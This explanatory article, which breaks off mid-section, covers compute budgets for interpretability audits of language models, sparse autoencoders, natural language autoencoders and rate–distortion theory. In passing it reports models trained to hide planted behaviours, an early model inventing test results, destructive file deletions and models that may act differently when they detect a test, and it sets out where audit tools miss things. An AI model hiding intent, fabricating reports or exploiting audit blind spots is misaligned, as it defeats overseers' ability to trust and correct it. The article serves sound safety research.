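# How much compute to spend on interpretability audits of frontier AI models

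## What is an interpretability audit, and what does it spend compute on?

An interpretability audit investigates an AI model for safety problems by examining its internal activity as well as its outputs. The audited models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Companies audit them before release to look for unintended tendencies, such as misleading users or behaving well only when a test seems to be under way. The findings inform the judgement about whether the model is safe enough to release. Nearly every step of an audit runs on the same kind of chips that train and serve the models, so someone has to decide how much computing time, or compute, to use.

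### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which is typically thousands of numbers long. To do this, the layer computes an adjustment to the previous layer's activation, drawing on earlier tokens as well, and adds it to that activation. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The model uses the final sum to compute a probability for every possible next token. Anything that affects the next token, such as the language of the conversation or a guess about who the user is, has to be present in these numbers in some form.

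A model's activations, the numbers its layers compute, are hard to interpret because they carry no labels and a single one rarely stands for one thing. A single neuron's activation is often high for several unrelated subjects. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from two hypotheses that would explain this. The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents a meaningful property as a direction in the space of activations, called a feature. The superposition hypothesis is that a model fits in more features than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

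To see how this affects neurons, suppose an activation has only two numbers and the model must represent three properties. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first number changes when any of the three properties is present, so it is hard to identify the property from that number alone, although the three directions remain distinct. The properties interfere with each other when several occur together, but the scheme works because few usually do. Two dimensions leave little room, but a space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

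### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

If features are directions, an auditor would like a dictionary of them and, for each activation, a short list of entries that add up to it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to supply both. Its encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength for each of the $F$ features in the dictionary:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_i \cdot x + b_i\right)$$

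Here $w_i$ is a learned list of weights, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, which leaves most features switched off. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction $d_i$ by its strength, adds up the results, and adds a learned constant $c$:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The output $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to make the following loss small, on average over a large stock of activations:

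$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left( \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2 \right)$$

The squared error pushes the network towards an accurate copy. The other term is a sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active feature. Without it, a dictionary with more entries than the activation has numbers could copy every activation almost perfectly and explain nothing. The penalty multiplies each strength by $\lVert d_i \rVert_2$, the length of the feature's direction. Otherwise the network could lower the penalty without changing the copy, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate. The researcher chooses the constant $\lambda$, which sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy.

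To say how good the copy is, researchers usually quote the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is what one gets by guessing the average every time, and an FVE of 1 is a perfect copy. The sparsity penalty plays no part in it.

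Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) by the reconstructions was at least 65 per cent. The other 35 per cent or less is the residual, the part of the activation that the features do not reproduce. FVE does not show whether the residual contains anything dangerous.

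Any explanation loses some of this kind of information. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them, and they measure simplicity partly by an explanation's description length in bits. A description that uses a few hundred features per token is compressed, and at the accuracy Templeton and colleagues reached, it also loses information.

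An SAE produces numbered features that the auditor still has to interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that outputs prose instead. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a description of roughly 500 tokens. The second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for a small squared error between the original and reconstructed activations, so FVE applies here too, with text in place of the list of features.

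Because an NLA does not assume that information lies along fixed directions, it may pick up things an SAE misses. But its descriptions can also be false, since nothing in the training objective requires them to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false details at a substantial rate. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, an NLA may name a king whom the text never mentions. Broad themes were more reliable than specifics, as were claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens compared with claims that appeared once.

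### What outputs alone can miss

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment auditing as the investigation of AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours, and sorts auditing tools by the access they need. Black-box tools need only inputs and outputs. For example, an auditor can write the start of the model's answer and let it continue, or have it generate the user's next message instead of its own. White-box tools read or change the model's internal activations. To compare the two kinds, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 target models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was trained further not to admit to it. Their auditing agent did best with black-box tools.

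The argument for spending compute on internal access anyway is that a deceptive model would control its outputs. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the tests on those models, Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently clever model could fool its assessments by hiding its intent or its capabilities. The same document describes a case where a white-box reading added evidence. An early version of the model reported the results of test runs in a chat where it had no means of running code. A careful reader could work out from the transcript alone that the results were invented, but not whether the model had blundered or was registering the falsehood as it wrote. The NLA descriptions offered evidence on that question, including the phrase "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary", but NLAs often get details wrong, so this evidence is not proof.

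### Where the compute goes

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. As a rule of thumb, a language model that uses $N$ parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs about $2N$ operations to process a token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training takes about $6N$ per token because it also requires calculating how to change every parameter. A model that uses 100 billion parameters would therefore need about $2 \times 10^{11}$ operations for each token it reads or writes.

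An interpretability audit uses compute for five kinds of work: collecting activations, training the tool that explains them, labelling what the tool finds, investigating suspicious cases, and testing hypotheses by intervention. The audit in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview is a convenient example because it included all five.

**Collecting activations** means running the model on text and recording the numbers at a chosen layer. The amount needed depends on the purpose. The white-box tools in AuditBench that read activations did so on 50 generic prompts, while an SAE needs far more for training. Templeton and colleagues showed their SAEs each activation only once, so each additional training step needed new ones. The layer also matters. In one test on a model with a planted hidden motive, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to the motive with an NLA trained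 on a layer just before the model's midpoint, but none with NLAs trained on layers two-thirds of the way through. An auditor unsure which layer to read may therefore have to spend compute on more than one tool.

**Training the explaining tool** uses compute before the audit has found anything. For an SAE, the compute grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so doubling both takes four times as much. An NLA requires training two language models, one of them as large as the target. How often a lab must retrain a tool depends on how well it still works after the model changes. Anthropic trained its SAE for Mythos Preview on one snapshot from the later phase of training and warns that its white-box findings, which came from various early versions, may not fully represent the final model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between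 differently fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully.

**Labelling** is necessary because a trained SAE yields directions without names. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) summarises the usual procedure, in which a language model describes a feature from the examples that activate it most strongly, and researchers then test whether the description predicts the feature's activity on held-out examples. Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus grade, from 0 to 3, how well a feature's description matched the text that activated it. About 65 per cent of the features in the 34-million-feature SAE were dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves some 12 million live ones. At an assumed 2,000 tokens of reading and writing each, labelling them all would take 24 billion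 tokens. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead began with a list of worrying concepts, such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and used pairs of contrasting texts to find the features that matched. This takes less compute, but a list drawn up in advance covers only the problems somebody thought of. Anthropic also added features that had stood out when its staff examined individual transcripts.

**Investigation** starts with a filter that takes little compute. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts from training, computed each chosen feature's highest activation on each transcript, and flagged those in the top 1 per cent relative to a reference set. If new transcripts resemble the reference set, 100,000 of them will produce about 1,000 flags per feature whether or not anything is wrong, so the choice of threshold depends partly on how much the auditors have time to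 read. A pipeline built on Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups where the feature was active for a harmless reason, such as the model reading a text about deception. People reviewed the most concerning groups by hand, and a count of operations does not include the hours they spent.

The filter can be broad because checking a single feature takes almost no compute once the activation is available. If the hypothetical model above has activations of 10,000 numbers, checking one feature takes about $2 \times 10^{4}$ operations per token. An NLA description of the same token takes about $10^{14}$, or five billion times as many, because a model as large as the target has to write some 500 tokens. Auditors therefore reserve NLAs for small, preselected samples. In the audit of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave a Claude-based investigator an NLA and ran it over transcripts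 that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, most of them from an early version of the model. The investigator's own reasoning also takes compute. Sheshadri and colleagues gave theirs 25,000 tokens per investigation, after which it had to name its ten best guesses, and ran it 16 times for each combination of target and tool set.

Auditors **test by intervention** because a plausible explanation can be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two research teams whose apparently valid explanations of the same model, on the same task, contradict each other. A feature may also be active without influencing what the model does next. Auditors usually check this by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

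Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet. When Claude Opus 4.6 had finished a first line ending in "grab it", the NLA's description suggested a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They rewrote the description around a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then used "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". Establishing a result like that takes many runs, and the number of runs multiplies with the number of directions and steering strengths tested. To study destructive actions by Mythos Preview, such as deleting files the user wanted to keep, Anthropic cut real transcripts off just before the damage and had the model write new continuations under many different steering directions.

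### The decision a lab faces

New models arrive quickly. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. Some checks must be done in far less time. According to jc-aiwiki's *claude mythos preview*, a secondary source, Anthropic kept that model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while staff ran about twelve lightweight assessments in parallel. Important safety claims rest partly on such work. One of the numbered claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) is unlikely given the company's alignment assessment. In September the company put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather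 than very low".

With more compute, a lab can train a larger dictionary, examine more transcripts and test more hypotheses, and its explanations improve. But they remain incomplete. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues left up to 35 per cent of the variance unexplained, and the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left 20 to 40 per cent. Somebody must still sign a statement about the model's safety before the release date, while part of what the model computes is unaccounted for. The lab has to decide how much compute to spend on shrinking that part, and what the person who signs may claim about the rest.

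## How does rate–distortion theory describe an explanation?

A lab that wants a more accurate explanation of an activation must either accept a longer one or find a more efficient way to write it. Rate–distortion theory, a branch of information theory founded by Claude Shannon in the mid-twentieth century, describes this tradeoff between length and accuracy. In Shannon's model of communication, a sender observes a signal and transmits a description, and a receiver rebuilds the signal from it. The rate is the average length of the description in bits, and the distortion is the average error in the rebuilt signal. In an SAE, the encoder is the sender, the list of active features and their strengths is the description, and the decoder is the receiver. Shannon's theorems are established mathematics, but applying them to SAEs is recent and relies on assumptions that real activations only partly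 meet.

### The fewest bits for a given error

Suppose the receiver will accept an average error of at most $D$. Shannon's rate–distortion function gives the fewest bits that suffice:

$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat{x} \mid x)\,:\; \mathbb{E}[d(x,\hat{x})] \le D} I(X;\hat{X})$$

Here $d$ measures the error between an original $x$ and its copy $\hat{x}$. SAE training uses squared error, though the theory allows other measures. The rule $p(\hat{x} \mid x)$ chooses a copy for each original, possibly at random. The mutual information $I(X;\hat{X})$ is the number of bits by which seeing the copy reduces uncertainty about the original, and $R(D)$ is its minimum over all rules that keep the average error within $D$. Shannon proved that no code can keep the average error within $D$ using fewer than $R(D)$ bits per signal, but that a code can come as close to $R(D)$ as one likes if it describes long runs of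 signals together.

The rate–distortion function falls as the permitted error grows, and its curve is convex. A sender who uses a short, inaccurate code half the time and a long, accurate code the other half gets the average of the two rates and the average of the two errors, so the best possible curve can never lie above the straight line between two achievable points. Returns therefore diminish, in that as the best description gets longer, each additional bit removes no more error than the bit before it.

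For a single number drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the function has a simple form under squared error:

$$R(D) = \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 \frac{\sigma^2}{D} \quad \text{for } D < \sigma^2, \qquad R(D) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

If the permitted error is as large as the variance, the receiver can guess the average every time and needs no description. Below that, the ratio $D/\sigma^2$ is one minus the FVE, so an FVE of 0.8 requires $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 5$, or 1.16 bits. Each halving of the error takes another half a bit, so an FVE of 0.9 requires 1.66 bits and an FVE of 0.95 requires 2.16. For an activation made of 10,000 independent numbers with equal variance, an FVE of 0.8 would take about 11,600 bits, and each further halving of the error would take another 5,000. These figures are upper bounds, because under squared error a Gaussian takes more bits to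 describe than any other distribution with the same variance. A sender can also extend a short description of a Gaussian into a longer one without wasting bits, a property called successive refinement.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a good code takes advantage of this. Suppose an activation has three independent Gaussian components with variances 4, 1 and 0.25. By the formula above, one more small fraction of a bit spent on a component reduces its error in proportion to the error that remains. The sender should therefore always spend the next fraction on the component with the largest remaining error. This brings the errors of the described components down to a common level, and any component whose variance is already below that level gets nothing. Engineers call the procedure reverse water-filling. With the level at 0.5, it gives:

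| Variance of the component | Bits spent | Error left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The description takes 2 bits and leaves an error of 1.25 out of a total variance of 5.25, an FVE of 0.76. Splitting the 2 bits evenly among the components would give an FVE of only 0.60. The best description omits the weakest component entirely until the budget exceeds 3 bits. A description with a high FVE may therefore leave out some directions entirely, however important they are for safety.

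The water-filling formula is exact only for Gaussian components, and for others it can fall well short of the best allocation in practice. *Query Independent Variable Rate Visual Token Coding* (2026) compares ways of dividing bits among visual tokens, the lists of numbers in which a model receives an image. Water-filling by formula came out close to giving every token the same number of bits, because the tokens' errors did not fall as the formula assumed. Measuring how each token's error falls as its bits increase, and allocating bits by those curves, disturbed the model's output on image captions 34 to 43 per cent less than the formula did. A lab that wanted to allocate description length across layers or features would probably have to measure such curves too.

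### How long is an SAE's explanation?

Engineers trace rate–distortion curves by minimizing a sum of the same form as the SAE loss, but with description length in place of the sparsity penalty. Each value of $\lambda$ gives one point on the curve. The sparsity penalty is only a proxy for description length and can be misleading.

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes measuring an explanation in bits instead of counting its active features. If fewer active features were always better, the ideal dictionary would have one entry for every activation in the dataset, so that only one feature was active each time. Such a dictionary would be a list of stored examples and would explain nothing. Counting bits penalises it because pointing to an entry takes more bits in a larger dictionary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this as a move from parsimony, the number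 of entities in an explanation, to conciseness, its length in bits.

If $k$ features are active out of $F$, and each strength takes $B$ bits, then the length is at most

$$k \left( B + \log_2 F \right)$$

With 64 active features out of 65,536 and 8 bits per strength, that is 64 × (8 + 16), or 1,536 bits. The bound is loose because it pays for the order in which the sender lists the features, and the order carries no information. A sender who numbers every possible set of 64 features, and transmits only the number of the set, needs

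$$\log_2 \binom{65{,}536}{64} + 64 \times 8 \approx 728 + 512 = 1{,}240 \text{ bits}$$

The same calculation can be used to compare the tools of real audits. It gives about 7,900 bits for the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, which has 34 million features, with at most 300 active on an average token. An NLA's description of 500 tokens, from an assumed vocabulary of 100,000, can hold at most 8,300 bits. The true figure must be far lower, since fluent prose is predictable.

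Whether an SAE compresses activations depends on what you compare it with. Ayonrinde and colleagues take a public SAE for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 65 of 25,000 features active and 7 bits for the strength of each active feature. By their bound, its code takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending all 768 numbers of the activation at 7 bits each. They report 13,993 bits for a dictionary with one entry per activation, but they multiplied two terms that their formula adds. The correct figure is about 2,006 bits, so the SAE's code is still the shortest of the three.

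But the SAE's copy captures only 93 per cent of the variance, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge. By Shannon's formula, that accuracy requires at most 1.92 bits per number, so a code with no features could in principle describe the 768 numbers in about 1,470 bits, or fewer if their variances are unequal. At equal accuracy, then, the SAE's advantage is much smaller than the raw figures suggest, and it may vanish.

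If so, we need a reason other than brevity to use SAEs. Ayonrinde and colleagues want explanations to have a property they call independent additivity, which means that a reader can understand each feature without checking which others are active, and that the explanation of the whole is the sum of the explanations of the parts. Among codes with this property, they prefer the shortest. They fix a tolerable error, train SAEs of many widths and sparsities that meet it, round the feature strengths as coarsely as that error allows, and keep the SAE with the shortest code.

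Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Narrow dictionaries with many active features learned small fragments and dots, while very wide ones with few active features learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. The dictionary with the shortest code fell in between, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. This is encouraging, but digits are far simpler than a language model's activations, and the judgement that strokes are the better features comes from looking at them. The procedure also requires training several SAEs instead of one, which they concede may take a lot of compute.

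A second argument concerns feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks one feature into several narrower ones. Suppose French and legal language each occur on 10 per cent of tokens, independently of each other. A dictionary can have two features, "French" and "legal", or three that never occur together, "French but not legal", "legal but not French" and "French legal text". The larger dictionary is always sparser, here with 0.19 active features per token on average against 0.20. Yet its code is slightly longer, at 0.954 bits per token against 0.938, so a lab that counts bits would keep the smaller dictionary.

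If the two properties nearly always occur together, on 9 per cent of tokens, adding a combined feature shortens the description. The three-feature code takes 0.60 bits, against 0.94 for two features described separately. Counting bits therefore gives a rule for when to split a feature, whereas counting features would always favour splitting. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and claim that this change of measure solves the problems of unwanted splitting, choosing a dictionary size and the uniqueness of the explanation. Their evidence comes from toy examples and MNIST, which is not enough to show that these problems are solved for language models.

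### Does the dictionary count?

The 1,240 bits are of no use to a receiver who lacks the dictionary. With 65,536 directions of 10,000 numbers each, the dictionary is enormous, and researchers disagree about whether to charge for it. Ayonrinde and colleagues include it in their definition, then set it aside on the grounds that its size is fixed while the codes grow with the amount of data. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, leave it out from the start, as equipment that sender and receiver already share. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, spread it over the $N$ tokens it serves:

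$$L = \text{active set} + \text{strengths} + \text{residual} + \frac{1}{N}\,\text{dictionary}$$

This last version suits audits best because it shows when the dictionary matters. Fel and colleagues count about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 N$ bits for each free number in the dictionary. At that rate, the dictionary above adds about 6,500 bits per token if it is used for a million tokens, which is five times the length of the code, but fewer than 10 if it is used for a billion. A lab can therefore ignore the dictionary's length when it monitors a whole training run, but not when it trains an SAE to read a few hundred transcripts.

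If the dictionary counts towards description length, the shortest code may leave out rare features that matter to an audit. A feature that is active on ten tokens in a million adds about 100,000 bits to the dictionary, or 10,000 bits per use, while naming it and giving its strength takes around 24 bits each time. A code chosen only for its length could well drop that feature, and those ten tokens may be the deception the audit is looking for. Description length is therefore a poor guide to which rare features an auditor should keep, although it is a reasonable guide to how a model organises common material.

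The formula also measures the residual in bits. Fel and colleagues fix a target error and use a version of water-filling to calculate how many more bits would reduce the residual to that level. This makes two tools with different FVEs comparable, because the less accurate tool's total includes the extra bits needed to make up for what it left out.

Fel and colleagues used this to test dictionaries made of blocks, small groups of directions that switch on together. Blocks save bits because the sender names a block instead of each direction in it. Naming 16 active blocks of four directions, out of 16,384 blocks, takes about 180 bits, while naming 64 separate directions out of 65,536 takes 728. They trained 288 such dictionaries and ordinary SAEs on DINOv3, a model that processes images. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions, usually at two to four dimensions per block. They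 consider the advantage of blocks more reliable than the exact best size, because description length changed little around the minimum. If language models are similar, today's SAE explanations are long partly because their dictionaries use single directions, and not only because the models are complex.

### The price of features with a single meaning

A short and accurate code can still be hard to read, because one feature may stand for several things. Mencattini and colleagues add this as a third quantity beside rate and distortion. They suppose that each activation is a sum of true concept directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$, of which only a few are present at a time. Rate is the average number of active features, and distortion is the average squared error. Polysemanticity measures how far the dictionary's $m$ directions $d_i$ are from matching single concepts:

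$$P = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left( 1 - \max_{\ell} \cos^2(d_i, v_\ell) \right)$$

A feature that points exactly along one concept contributes 0. A feature halfway between two perpendicular concepts has a squared cosine of ½ with each, and contributes ½. The central object is then the lowest rate available to any SAE $\theta$ in a given class that keeps within a limit on error and a limit on polysemanticity:

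$$R^*(D_0, P_0) = \inf_{\theta} \left\{ R(\theta) : D(\theta) \le D_0,\ P(\theta) \le P_0 \right\}$$

Tightening the limit on polysemanticity can never lower this rate, because it only removes candidates. That much is true of any data and any class of SAEs. It is also a weak result, since it allows the extra cost to be zero. To show that the cost is sometimes positive, Mencattini and colleagues need stronger assumptions: the concepts are perpendicular and of unit length, each is either fully present or absent, the SAE has no offsets, and its features are plain sums of concepts. Under these assumptions, a dictionary in which every feature has one meaning obeys an exact identity:

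$$D + R = \text{expected number of active concepts}$$

This holds because such a dictionary either reports or omits each concept that is present. Reporting a concept uses one active feature and leaves no error, while omitting it uses no feature and leaves a squared error of 1. Either way, the concept adds exactly 1 to the sum.

Suppose, for example, that two concepts are both present on 20 per cent of tokens, each is present alone on 5 per cent, and neither is present on the remaining 70 per cent. The expected number of active concepts per token is 0.5.

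| Dictionary | Rate | Distortion | Sum | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, for concept A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two features, one for each concept | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One mixed feature, active when both are present | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The mixed feature has a lower rate and a lower error than the single feature for A. The identity implies that single-meaning features need a rate of at least 0.4, twice that of the mixed feature, to reduce the error to 0.1. An SAE trained for sparsity and accuracy will therefore tend to merge the concepts. If each concept were present alone on 20 per cent of tokens and both together on 5 per cent, the mixed feature would leave an error of 0.4, and the feature for A would be more accurate. Whether merging helps depends on how often the concepts occur together, not on whether they are correlated. For example, two independent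 concepts that are each present on 80 per cent of tokens occur together on 64 per cent, so merging them is worthwhile.

For an auditor, the danger is that an SAE merges two concepts the auditor needs to tell apart. If nearly every harmful request in the SAE's training data comes from a safety test, one feature might represent both "harmful request" and "this is a test". Nobody could then use that feature to tell whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that the remedy depends more on the data than on the SAE's design. Here, that would mean collecting activations from harmful requests outside tests and from tests without harmful requests, rather than enlarging the dictionary.

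How far the result applies to real models is uncertain. It assumes that concepts are perpendicular, which excludes superposition because perpendicular concepts cannot outnumber the dimensions of the space. However, Mencattini and colleagues found the same tradeoff in a simulation that breaks this assumption, with 20 concepts in six dimensions. The size of the penalty also depends on counting features instead of bits. Two single-meaning features that switch on only when both concepts are present rebuild exactly what the mixed feature rebuilds, and a code that sends the pair as one message needs no more bits. The reader then has two features to examine instead of one, but the description does not necessarily take more bits to send.

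Nobody knows the true concepts in a real model, so researchers use substitute measures of interpretability. Mencattini and colleagues propose a test of these measures. They argue that if one SAE has a lower rate and a lower error than another, it should also be more polysemantic, and a sound measure should rank the pair that way. They tested nine measures from SAEBench, a public benchmark, on SAEs for Google's open model Gemma. Random ranking would be wrong half the time. AutoInterp, in which a language model judges how well descriptions fit features, was wrong on 89 per cent of pairs for one type of SAE and 99 per cent for another. The best measure for the first type, based on simple classifiers, was wrong on 35 per cent.

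Large audits depend on automated labelling, so these results are a reason to check AutoInterp against cases with known answers. They are not yet a reason to discard it, because the test requires more than the theorem supports. The theorem concerns the best SAE available at each budget, while the test compares individual SAEs. One SAE can have fewer active features, less error and cleaner meanings than another because its training went better, and an accurate measure would then fail the test.

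### Compression inside the model

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that the activation an explanation compresses is itself a compressed copy of the model's features. The interference that superposition causes between features is a form of distortion. The paper describes two nested problems. In the first, the model compresses its features into a layer and loses some performance. In the second, the SAE compresses that layer's activations and introduces some reconstruction error.

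To measure the model's own compression, they train an SAE and compute each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation strength over many samples. From the shares they get an effective number of features:

$$F_{\text{eff}} = 2^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Four features with equal shares count as four, but four with shares of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ have an entropy $H$ of 1.75 bits and count as about 3.4, because the smaller shares add less. Dividing this count by the number of dimensions gives the degree of superposition, and a value above 1 means that features must overlap.

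Bereska and colleagues checked the measure on 100 toy networks that squeeze 20 known features into five neurons. The estimates from SAEs correlated at 0.94 with reference values taken from the networks' weights. In one early layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, 21,000 SAE features were active at some point. The paper gives the effective number as 5,600 in the text and 10,000 in a figure caption, or roughly 11 and 20 effective features per dimension. Later layers had fewer, though the decline was not steady.

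A lab could use such counts to decide which layers need larger dictionaries, but only by comparing layers under identical SAE settings. When Bereska and colleagues weakened the sparsity penalty on a small test network, the count kept rising with dictionary size. They recommend comparisons over absolute numbers. Their step from entropy to a required number of neurons is also less rigorous than their wording implies. Shannon's result on entropy concerns messages that carry one symbol at a time, whereas many features are active at once, and the calculation ignores which features occur together. Those co-occurrences drive the merging of concepts in the work of Mencattini and colleagues.

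### What the encoder has to compute

Shannon's theory puts no limit on the sender's computation, which is its most serious omission for an audit budget. $R(D)$ is the length of the shortest description that exists, however long it takes to find. Even with a finished dictionary, choosing the best set of features for one activation is hard, because there are about $10^{219}$ ways to pick 64 features out of 65,536. Fel and colleagues note for their blocks that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. An SAE's encoder avoids this search by choosing features in a single pass, which takes about $1.3 \times 10^9$ operations for an activation of 10,000 numbers, but the error may be larger than with the best set.

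Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a theory of information that limits the observer's computation. Among programs that run within a time limit $T$, they choose the one that minimises the sum of its own length and the length of the data encoded with its help. The program's length, which they call epiplexity, measures the structure that an observer with that much time can extract, and the length of the encoded data measures what still looks random to that observer.

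Finzi and colleagues' clearest case is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string. A million bits made from a 256-bit seed contain at most 256 bits of information in Shannon's sense. They prove that to an observer who has realistic computing time but not the seed, such a string is almost entirely random and has almost no structure to learn. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, as most of cryptography does. It concerns exact descriptions, not lossy ones, and Finzi and colleagues do not apply it to interpretability.

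With those reservations, the theory helps interpret an SAE's residual. Finzi and colleagues show that allowing more computing time can shorten the best description but never lengthen it. Something similar probably holds for lossy explanations: a part of the activation that looks like noise to a one-pass encoder may have a short description that a search using more compute would find. The rate and error measured for a particular SAE may therefore not be the best achievable. To reduce the error, a lab can accept a longer description, with more active features for somebody to read, or use more compute to find a better description of the same length.

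## Which kind of error should an audit measure?

Rate–distortion theory gives the shortest description for a given error, but the user has to decide what counts as an error. The examples so far used the squared distance between an activation and its copy. An auditor may care more about whether the copy would make the model behave the same way, or whether the explanation is true. These aims can conflict, and compute spent on one may do little to advance the others.

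Take again the activation with three independent components, of variance 4, 1 and 0.25, and a budget of 2 bits. Suppose that the model's predictions are 16 times as sensitive to squared error in the weakest component as in the other two. The best use of the 2 bits then depends on the goal:

| Variance of the component | Bits, to minimise squared error | Error left | Bits, to preserve predictions | Error left |
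|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.06 |

The description that preserves predictions has an FVE of 0.61, against 0.76 for the other. But if we weight each error by the model's sensitivity to it, its total error is 3 instead of 5.

For most audits, the change in the model's predictions is the better default, as long as the lab measures it on the kind of input the audit is about. FVE is still a precise way to compare versions of one tool on the same activations, and it takes little compute. Neither measure shows whether an explanation is true, so labs need separate tests with known answers to check that.

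### What a high FVE can hide

FVE divides the squared error by the total variance, so a single direction with a huge variance can dominate it. Many language models have such a direction. On a few tokens, often including the first one in a text, some of the numbers in the activation are far larger than usual. Researchers call these massive activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten language models and found that 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers lay along one direction. If that direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, the unexplained share $U$ is

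$$U = w\,U_{1} + (1 - w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

where $U_1$ is the unexplained share along the dominant direction and $U_{\text{rest}}$ is the unexplained share of everything else. An SAE copies the dominant direction almost perfectly, so $U$ is close to $(1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, $w$ is about 0.999. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on it explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance and left 33 per cent of the rest unexplained.

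This problem affects published SAEs to very different degrees. In Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction is typically 2.1 times the overall unexplained share. In three other collections, the two differ by 5 per cent or less. Data preparation accounts for some of the difference. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, for example, rescale each activation before encoding it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also rescale every activation to the same length before training an NLA, which should make the FVE of NLAs less vulnerable to this problem.

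A lab can report FVE without the dominant direction using almost no extra compute, since this requires no new SAE. If the lab is training a new SAE anyway, it can remove the direction from the activations first and add it back to the output. When Delisle and Tan did this, the error on the rest of the activation fell by 34 per cent for Qwen and by 1 to 5 per cent for their other models.

### Measuring the change in predictions

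To find out whether a reconstruction keeps what the model uses, researchers run the model, replace the activation at one layer with its copy $\hat{x}$, and let the later layers finish the computation. They then compare the model's probabilities for the next token before the replacement, $p$, with those after it, $q$. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

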